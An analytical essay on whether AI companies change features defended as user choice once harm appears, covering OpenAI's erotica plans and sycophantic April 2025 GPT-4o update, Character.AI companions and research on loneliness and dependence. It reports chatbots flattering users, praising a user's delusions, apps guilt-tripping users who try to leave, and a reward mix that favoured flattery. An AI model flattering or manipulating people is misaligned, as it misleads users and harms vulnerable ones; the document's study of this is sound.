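# Do AI companies change course when features defended as user choice are shown to cause harm?

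## What the test asks and which features it concerns

Companies that run AI chatbots often defend a risky feature by saying that users should be free to choose it. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that an adult who asks ChatGPT for flirtatious talk should get it, and that the company's internal phrase for the principle is "Treat our adult users like adults". Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 150,000 and 70,000 people in every hundred million users. The figures do not establish that ChatGPT caused any of this, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect. Still, soon after promising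 adults more freedom, OpenAI had reason to think that some of them were not doing well with the freedom they already had.

The responsiveness test is a way to judge whether a deployer's appeal to user choice is sincere, based on how its policy changes when evidence of harm arrives. A *deployer* is the company that offers an AI system to users and sets its rules, whether or not it built the model. OpenAI is a deployer, and so is a small firm that rents a model and gives it a name and a personality. An *autonomy-framed feature* is a product feature or permission that the deployer defends, at least in part, on the ground that users should be free to choose it. The definition includes "at least in part" because companies rarely give only one reason for a decision.

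*Rationalization* means giving user choice as the reason for a policy that the deployer keeps for another reason, such as revenue or growth. When Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) pointed out that the move could help OpenAI sign up paying subscribers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarizes complaints by eight US state attorneys general who sued the company a year after Altman's announcement. The states allege that some models' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, shows that the company is working to increase engagement and build dependency. A commercial motive does not by itself make an appeal to choice false. A bookshop owner can make money from what people want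 to read and also believe in their right to read it.

Philosophers tend to use the word "rationalization" more narrowly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) write in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* that a person rationalizes when something like self-interest makes a conclusion attractive and then skews the search for reasons to support it. The person has to accept those reasons, at least weakly, so a deliberate lie does not count. The looser sense is more practical for companies, because an outsider who sees only the policy and the press release cannot tell whether executives believe the reasons they give.

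Schwitzgebel and Ellis also offer two diagnostic questions. The first is whether the person would have kept the conclusion without the stated justification. Evidence of harm comes close to testing this in a company, because if people turn out not to have been choosing freely, the justification fails and outsiders can see whether the company drops the policy. The second is whether the same person would have found the justification good enough if they had no stake in the conclusion. This is much harder to observe in a company, since it would require a feature that users want and that earns the deployer nothing. Schwitzgebel and Ellis stress that neither question is conclusive. A biased reasoner sometimes finds a good argument, and sometimes drops a favoured conclusion for lack of a presentable one.

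### Strong and weak links to choice

How much the test can show depends on how firmly the deployer defended the feature as user choice. Adult content is the clearest case. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content and called this a move away from "AI paternalism". When critics attacked the later plan for erotica, Altman replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". Choice of personality has also been defended openly. The October announcement promised a ChatGPT with more personality, and many users had already shown that they wanted a say when almost six thousand signed a petition to keep an older model, GPT-4o, after OpenAI replaced it.

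Companion chatbots, which play a persistent character with whom users form a personal or romantic relationship, are less directly connected to user choice. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, appealed to users' rights after a mother sued over her teenage son's death. Its lawyers argued that the suit would violate the public's right to receive protected speech, Courthouse News reports. A defence that lawyers raise in response to a suit is weak evidence of why the company built the feature, but it commits the company to a claim about its users' interests that it can later be held to. Character.AI also announced new safety measures on the same day as the suit, according to The Independent, so the legal defence and the policy change need to be considered together.

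Internal content rules, which tell a company's staff what a chatbot may say, have the weakest link to user choice, because users cannot choose rules they have never seen. A news report revealed in August 2025 that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The Meta case is useful mainly for comparison, because it shows how a company responds when it cannot easily argue that users asked for the feature.

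### The argument in five premises

The reasoning behind the test is simple enough to set out in full, and every premise is open to doubt.

1. A deployer that respects choice values it only where choices are informed and voluntary. OpenAI has accepted something close to this. Altman's principle extends freedom "as far as possible without causing harm", and Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes a promise to treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from others. Yet many people who believe in free choice also defend ill-informed and half-compulsive choices, such as smoking, so respect for choice may carry no such condition.

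2. Some evidence shows that this condition fails. Users may not have known what months of use would do to them, or they may have come to depend on the chatbot so heavily that stopping no longer felt possible. But signs of distress among users may show only that distressed people turn to chatbots.

3. Such a deployer would then change the policy promptly and in proportion. A proportionate change protects the people whose choices are not free and leaves everyone else alone as far as it can. Since almost any workable change also takes something from adults who chose with open eyes, a sincere deployer might have good reason to go slowly.

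4. A deployer that is rationalizing would not, unless forced. If its real reason is revenue, the evidence of harm leaves that reason standing, and the policy should stand too until a court, a regulator or bad publicity makes it too expensive. Against this, D’Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, argues that rationalizers have to keep their story plausible and therefore do bend to the evidence in part, which would lead some rationalizing deployers to make unforced changes.

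5. So the deployer's response reveals which it is. The trouble is that people who invent a reason after the fact often come to hold it, as Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, observes, and a company that did the same could pass the test with a defence that began as a pretext.

D'Cruz gives the example of Fred, an academic whose paper a journal has rejected. Fred has an answer to every criticism: the work is too creative for the referees, the referees are lazy, nobody could be expected to read all that literature. He does engage with the evidence, but he settled on his conclusion before he looked at it, and he uses the evidence to build a story that gets him there. Sometimes he will fail, because the story has to sound right. One tactic D'Cruz describes is to rest the case on empirical claims that others will struggle to check. A deployer can easily make such claims, since it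 holds the conversation logs and outsiders do not. This is one reason to have companies commit to indicators of harm before the evidence comes in.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage such a doubt does. What a response tells an observer depends on how much likelier it is from a sincere deployer than from a rationalizing one:

odds of sincerity after the response = odds before × P(response | sincere) / P(response | rationalizing)

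Suppose, with invented numbers, that sincere deployers make a prompt, unforced change 60% of the time and rationalizing deployers do so 20% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a deployer is sincere should be 75% confident after seeing such a change. Now suppose that D'Cruz is right about companies as well as about Fred, and that rationalizing deployers make such changes 50% of the time. The same change would then raise the observer's confidence only to about 55%, so it would be weak evidence of sincerity. A change made under a court order is even weaker evidence, because both kinds of deployer would make it.

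### Judging a company that has no single mind

We normally attribute sincerity to people. Corporations have neither minds nor bodies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* notes, and talk of a firm's intentions may just be shorthand for the intentions of certain people in it. In work that began in 1979, the philosopher Peter French argued instead that a firm has an internal decision-making structure through which it causes events and acts intentionally, and that this makes it morally responsible for what it does. Lecture notes from Youngstown State University describe the structure as a chart of positions and levels of power, to which French added rules for recognizing when a decision counts as company policy. Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, also holds that corporations are agents in a straightforward sense.

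The responsiveness test rests on a weaker claim than French's. A company needs only a procedure that turns information into policy, so that outsiders can ask which information changes the policy. OpenAI has described part of its procedure for mental health risks. Staff define a type of harm, start measuring it, review their definitions with outside experts, retrain the model or change the product, and then measure again. These steps don't include a level of harm at which a feature must be removed, so that decision is made elsewhere in the company.

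The erotica plan shows why the procedure matters more than anyone's private beliefs. OpenAI put the plan on hold in March 2026. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) gives the company's explanation that it wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making a product decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes pressure from advisers who warned of unhealthy attachment, employees who doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and investors who saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to its reputation. All of these people, including Altman, may have been sincere, but the test is whether the advisers' warning would have stopped the feature if the investors had been keen on it.

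### How a deployer changes a chatbot's behaviour

Whether a response was prompt depends partly on what the company had to do. Some changes take minutes and others take months of work.

A chatbot begins as a model trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. Then, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or software rate its attempts, and adjust it to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Much of a chatbot's personality, including any habit of flattery, comes from this stage.

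A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight. The deployer can rewrite it quickly because the model doesn't need retraining. But the model may not follow the instructions reliably, especially in a long conversation.

A new model version is either the old model with further training or a different model that replaces it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. On OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, an update that October raised the share of answers that met the company's standards to 92%, from 27% for the August version of GPT-5.

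A filter is software separate from the model that checks a message, an answer or an account, and then blocks, redirects or restricts it. OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a system from August 2026 that automatically places users in a restricted version if it estimates that they are under 18. This age prediction uses behaviour and account data, and The Next Web reports that it was wrong for about one user in ten in internal tests.

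These methods differ in how much choice they take away from users as well as in speed. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks that become clear only over time. In the company's internal testing, users showed no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. If most people cannot notice a safeguard, it takes away very little choice, and a deployer would struggle to cite choice as a reason to leave it out. Withdrawing a model that people have grown attached to takes away more.

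The teenagers' version has already become an argument about sincerity. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes it as an admission that OpenAI can switch off harmful features at will and chooses to leave them on for adults. OpenAI's stated principles imply an answer: it puts safety ahead of freedom for teenagers and lets adults decide more for themselves. A two-tier product fits both accounts equally well, so its existence cannot decide between them. What would help is a record of what happened to each feature once evidence against it came in. Between 2024 and 2026 three companies built up such a record:

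| Date | Company | Feature or permission | Evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to November 2025 | Character.AI | Open-ended companion chats for teenagers | Lawsuit over a teenager's death, then further suits | Safety measures on the day of the first suit; later an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | A more flattering ChatGPT | Complaints from users | Return to the earlier version within days |
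| August 2025 | Meta | Internal rules allowing romantic chats with children | News report | Removal of the passages |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Access to GPT-4o | Users' accounts of lost AI friendships and romances | Replacement by GPT-5, then restoration after protests |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI | Erotica for verified adults | Advisers' warnings; errors in age prediction | Two delays, then an indefinite hold |
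| September 2025 to August 2026 | OpenAI | Teenagers' use of the standard ChatGPT | Lawsuits alleging harm to minors | Parental controls, age prediction, then a separate version for teenagers |

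## What counts as evidence of harm, and when it should change a policy

The evidence facing the three companies included a mother's lawsuit, users' complaints, a news report and warnings from advisers. Some of it suggested that chatbots were hurting people, and some suggested that people had not really chosen what was hurting them. The difference matters when a company defends a feature as user choice. If a motorcyclist who has read the accident statistics rides anyway and gets hurt, the injury does not show that anything was wrong with the choice. But if the rider is 12 years old, or wrongly believes that the brakes work, the appeal to choice fails even without a crash.

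### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with people's liberty for their own good. A soft paternalist accepts it only where it is necessary to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop people who know exactly what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. He speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back by force until it was clear whether he knew about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist might keep holding him even if he knew about the damage and wanted to cross.

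Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Self* is perhaps the most influential modern work on the subject, allowed a little more. *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes his rule that the state may prevent self-harming conduct "only when it is substantially nonvoluntary or when temporary intervention is necessary" to find out whether it is voluntary. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that Feinberg based his opposition to hard paternalism on autonomy and personal sovereignty. That makes his rule a natural philosophical basis for OpenAI's promise to treat adults like adults.

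If OpenAI drops a feature, nobody is punished for using a rival's version, so the company needs much less justification than a legislature that wants to ban it. But a company that defends a feature as user choice is relying on an argument that holds only when users choose freely and knowingly. If they did not, the company has to respond or find a different defence. If informed adults are choosing something that makes them somewhat worse off, the company can refuse to change the feature and still be sincere. Critics who take every such refusal as a sign of bad faith are assuming that hard paternalism is correct, meaning that people's free and informed choices may be overridden for their own good.

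The distinction between soft and hard paternalism is easy to abuse. Pope, who defends hard paternalism under certain conditions, argues that Feinberg stretched the soft kind to cover interference that was actually hard paternalism. People could do the same with chatbots. If someone talks to a companion for six hours a day and is doing very badly, observers might infer from the harm alone that the person isn't choosing freely. By that reasoning, every sufficiently harmful choice would count as involuntary, and no company could defend allowing one. Evidence about whether a choice is free therefore has to come from something other than the harm itself, such as the user's age or a false belief about the product.

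### How a choice fails

Age is the simplest case. Mill said that his principle did not apply to children, and few defenders of free choice disagree. A deployer that learns that 13-year-olds are using a romantic chatbot needs to identify them and judge whether the risk is serious enough to act on, but it doesn't need to study whether they chose the chatbot wisely.

People in a mental health crisis are a similar case, though they are harder to identify. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them. Someone who is delusional cannot make a free and informed choice about a chatbot that agrees with the delusion, whatever started it. OpenAI's responsibility for the illness, however, would depend partly on whether ChatGPT caused or worsened it.

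Dependence is much harder to establish. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought Mill too optimistic about people's judgement of their own interests, listed passing desires and inner compulsion among the obstacles to voluntary choice. Heavy use can be a sign of compulsion or of people liking the product. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Character.AI users, 439 of whom were surveyed again after about a year. By then 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using it, so leaving was clearly possible for many. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to stay, which either dependence or satisfaction could explain. Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, or repeated failed attempts to cut down, would be better evidence of dependence.

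Hart's list also included subtle manipulation, evidence of which can come from the product itself. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The tactics, which included appeals to guilt and to the fear of missing out, significantly increased engagement. Anyone who reads the apps' replies can see that they pressure users to stay. A company that defends its companion as a free choice would have reason to remove these tactics even if no user had suffered.

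### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy is a subtler problem because users may not notice it and tend to like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Across three sets of prompts, the models did so 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

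The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such quarrels and read either a flattering reply or a candid one. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a candid model in an eight-turn live chat. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the candid one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels.

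Participants also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. This is a problem for the defence of user choice, because a company that treats high ratings and return visits as evidence of what users want would conclude that they want more flattery. Labelling replies as AI-generated seems unlikely to help much, since identical replies had about the same effect whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI. The flattery swayed people more if they saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that some of them mistook it for impartial advice.

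These results are limited evidence about free choice. They cover a single conversation and people's intentions, and the researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts in the live chats. People also enjoy compliments they know are exaggerated. An experiment that explained the effect to participants and then let them pick a model would better test whether they keep the preference when well informed.

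But some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never chose the chatbot, so the user's freedom is no defense against this part of the complaint. Under Mill's harm principle, third parties should be protected even from the choices of fully informed adults, although a missing apology is a rather weak reason to interfere.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released two of the three experiments as a preprint under the same title in October 2025, five months before the journal version, so a company's response time should be measured from October.

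### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Randomized experiments are the best evidence that a feature causes harm, because users are assigned to get the feature or not at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The next best evidence is studies that follow users over time without controlling who gets the feature, then counts of users in distress, and then individual cases. This ranking works well for common, mild harms such as loneliness, but not for rare and severe ones.

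In March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a trial of ordinary ChatGPT use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). They measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and, on a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

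On average, loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did socializing with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it and the season alone might explain both. With daily time held constant, people who used a voice ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics. Even these comparisons are not fully randomized, because they adjust for time spent, which the conditions affected. Participants who typed spent 4.35 minutes a day using ChatGPT, while those with the expressive voice spent 6.16.

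More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how long each person used it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but a bad month could still have led someone both to talk more and to feel lonelier. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours at a time. Even so, four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so from March 2025 the company had a reason to look harder at heavy use.

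In a more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the gap in loneliness persisted, at 0.16 standard deviations. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

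More than 80% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity rather than companionship, and some reported that without it they took their questions to friends, family or colleagues. If a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier because they ask it questions instead of asking a colleague, a company can reasonably tell its adult users and let them decide whether to use it. Withdrawing the product for that reason would be hard paternalism. However, the trial may have missed the people least free to make that decision, since everyone who joined had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week.

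The evidence on companion chatbots is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct link between people's initial level of Character.AI use and their well-being a year later. They did find small indirect links. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy use at the second survey was associated with less time with other people and lower well-being. But all three were measured in that same survey, so people could have used the chatbot more because they were unhappy. Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and those who didn't may have fared better or worse.

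Other studies report more favorable results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, cites two studies in which chatbots relieved loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites studies that link companion use to greater loneliness on average and identify a subgroup whose dependence deepens.

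These results are compatible because an average effect near zero can include many people who benefit slightly and a few who are badly hurt. A deployer that cites a reassuring average therefore hasn't addressed whether its product hurt a particular person, which is what a grieving family wants to know.

### From a small percentage to a number of people

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates cover some of the people whom small trials miss. Besides the figures for emotional attachment (0.15% of weekly users) and for possible psychosis or mania (0.07%), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts ChatGPT's users at the time at more than 800 million a week, so the number of people is at least:

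800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 for suicidal planning, and the same for emotional attachment

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 for psychosis or mania

Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three figures together would count them more than once. The total would be about 2.96 million people with no overlap between the groups and 1.2 million with as much overlap as possible.

The estimates are also less reliable than they look. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. As an invented example, suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users are in trouble, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1.12 million people, or 0.14% of users, and roughly seven in ten of those would be false alarms. A detector could also miss so many people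 that the true number is higher than its count.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be suicidal or psychotic in any week whatever software they use, and some of them will turn to a chatbot because they are in distress. The percentage could be the same whether ChatGPT makes their condition worse, makes it better or has no effect. To find out which, researchers would need a comparison, for instance between similar people who do and do not use it, or between users of two versions of the model.

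Trials of the usual size are too small for that comparison when the condition is rare. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, fewer than one of the 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A trial would need roughly 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could compare groups of that size whenever it gives a new version to some users before others.

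In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave answers short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often. That estimate measures the chatbot's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. Even the clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The counts are weak evidence of harm, but they are fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT has many users whose choices a sincere defender of autonomy could not simply defer to. The defence of user choice depends on those choices being free and informed, and a person in a manic episode may be unable to make such a choice, whether the chatbot caused the episode, worsened it or had nothing to do with it. After October 2025, OpenAI could no longer plausibly treat such people as hypothetical.

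### Lawsuits and individual cases

Individual cases usually rank last as evidence because one person's history cannot show how often something happens or what would have happened otherwise. Their great advantage is detail. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) quotes a father in Lebanon who believes that ChatGPT convinced his 15-year-old son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The father says that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone. A chat log can show what a chatbot told a vulnerable person over weeks or months, which no loneliness scale records, but it cannot show whether the boy would have lived if he had not used the chatbot.

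For a company that deploys a chatbot, a chat log may be reason enough to act. If the log shows the chatbot encouraging a delusion or discouraging someone from seeking help, the company knows its product can fail this way and can search its records for similar conversations. It doesn't need to know whether the failure caused a particular death before fixing the problem.

The number of lawsuits is a much poorer guide. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 used the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix note that their complaints share large identical passages, so the suits are hardly independent findings. Another group of 12 cases, consolidated in a San Francisco court, is more informative about who may be at risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes a motion that describes eight of them, and warns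 that such motions are partisan. Five of the eight allege wrongful death, and the people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. If the allegations are right, protections for teenagers would not have covered three of the five deaths.

None of this amounts to a legal finding. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court record as of 25 October 2026 and found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. One federal judge had allowed most of a mother's claims against Character Technologies to go forward, but the parties settled, which does not establish fault. There appears to have been no such ruling by early December, when KQED described families in San Francisco who were still learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) had announced three new suits on 16 October, including one over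 the death of the 15-year-old.

The lack of a liability ruling doesn't clear the companies either. Courts often don't decide whether a product hurt people, because the parties settle or the case is decided on another issue. A company could win, for example, because its chatbot's output counts as protected speech. So a deployer that waits for a court to find it liable before changing a setting is asking for more evidence than it could reasonably need.

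### How much evidence a change needs

The amount of evidence that a sincere deployer should require depends on what a change would cost if the evidence turned out to be wrong. A simple way to put this is that the company should act when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the feature causes the harm, H is the harm that the change would prevent if it does, and C is what the change takes from users. If a restriction costs users a tenth as much as the harm it might prevent, the company should act once it thinks the harm more than 10% likely. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but the formula shows what sincere people might disagree about.

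Someone who cares about autonomy will attribute a large part of C to overriding free and informed choices. That part is small or absent for a 13-year-old or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode, so weaker evidence should be enough to justify restricting them. It is largest for adults who understand the risk, and a sincere company might reasonably want a good trial before restricting them. Even for people in crisis, C is above zero because the chatbot may help some of them. OpenAI makes this argument when it says that ChatGPT can be a supportive space and guide people towards friends, family or a professional.

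Feinberg's allowance for temporary intervention also lets a company act on weaker evidence when it suspends a feature for a month to investigate, because a suspension takes less from users than permanent removal. Similarly, a bystander can grab a stranger's arm at the bridge before knowing what the stranger intends. But if the company suspends the feature indefinitely and never investigates whether users were choosing freely, the suspension becomes a ban, and the company owes users a better reason for it.

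The right change also depends on what is wrong with the choice. If people lack information, a warning interferes least. In Mill's example, shouting a warning would be enough if the man could understand it. A warning may not be enough against flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that people were swayed even when they knew they were reading an AI's reply, so the company may have to change the model itself. People who have become dependent may know what is happening and still be unable to stop. One mild response is to remind them to take a break, a feature OpenAI has added for long sessions. Another would be to stop chatbots from manipulating users who try to say goodbye.

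All of this assumes that the company has looked for evidence of harm. A company that never counts distressed users or compares versions of its chatbot can truthfully say it has no such evidence. Judging companies only by how they respond to the evidence they have would reward this ignorance and penalize OpenAI for publishing its estimates, so observers also have to consider what a company could easily have found out.

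## How fast OpenAI reversed a flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. How quick that response was depends on when OpenAI first had evidence that something was wrong.

*Lag* is the time between a deployer's having evidence of harm and its change of policy taking effect. The full process has four stages:

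1. Evidence of harm exists, perhaps only in chat logs that nobody has read.
2. The company knows about the evidence.
3. The company decides to change its policy.
4. The change takes effect for users.

A long wait between the first two stages suggests that the company isn't looking for harm. Between the second and third, managers weigh the evidence against their reasons for keeping the feature, so an observer can learn the most about sincerity from that wait. The last wait is mainly for engineering work. Lag strictly starts at the second stage, because a company can't respond to evidence it doesn't have. But if it could easily have looked and didn't, it is fairer to count from the first.

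### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user's joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called "absolutely brilliant". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

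After watching usage and feedback for two days, OpenAI's staff could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, later described system prompts as too blunt to steer this kind of behaviour reliably, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that every user had the older version by late Tuesday.

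OpenAI made a partial fix about three days after the rollout began and completed the full fix after about five. It spent most of the first three days working out that there was a problem. Once managers decided to act, the partial fix reached users within hours.

### How the flattery got in

During post-training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with a set of reward signals. Each signal measures something the company wants, such as accuracy, safety or whether users like the answer. The signals sometimes conflict, so the weight OpenAI gives each one strongly affects how the model learns to answer.

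The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the older signals score a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a share *w* of the total weight, the candid answer leads by

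0.2 × (1 − *w*) − 0.3 × *w* = 0.2 − 0.5*w*

With a quarter of the weight on thumbs ratings, the candid answer still leads by 0.075 points. If another change, such as new data, moved the scores 0.1 points towards flattery, that change alone would leave the candid answer 0.1 points ahead. With both changes, the flattering answer would lead by 0.025 points, and training would start to push the model towards it.

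Jang said that OpenAI had not intended the flattery, and nothing in the record contradicts this. But the company did choose this version deliberately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes how engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If people like flattery, choosing a version this way favours flattering ones, even when nobody has asked for them.

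### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared tasks. These covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that praised a user's delusion could easily pass them.

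The company also ran A/B tests, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests shared a flaw with the model's training, since both relied partly on users' approval. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers more highly, which suggests that such tests would make a flattering model look better instead of exposing the problem.

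The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model at length before launch, a step that OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that this model's behaviour felt "slightly off". Managers weighed these few subjective impressions against good test results and launched the update, a decision that OpenAI has since called "the wrong call".

That decision was harder to get right than it looks in hindsight, because testers' impressions must often be wrong and a company that stopped for every doubt would release very little. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, the public document on how they should behave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had begun work on its own but not finished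 it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had such tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he calls this only part of the story and asks what they would have shown. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

### When the clock starts

The five-day figure assumes that evidence first appeared when the update reached the public. There are several earlier places to start:

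| Start of the clock | Date | Days until the full rollback on 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| End of the rollout | 25 April | 4 |
| Start of the rollout | 24 April | 5 |
| Testers' warnings | Before 24 April; exact date unpublished | More than 5 |
| Strange emails from users to Altman | March | 29 to 59 |
| Internal discussion of sycophancy in GPT-4o | "For a while" before launch | Unknown |

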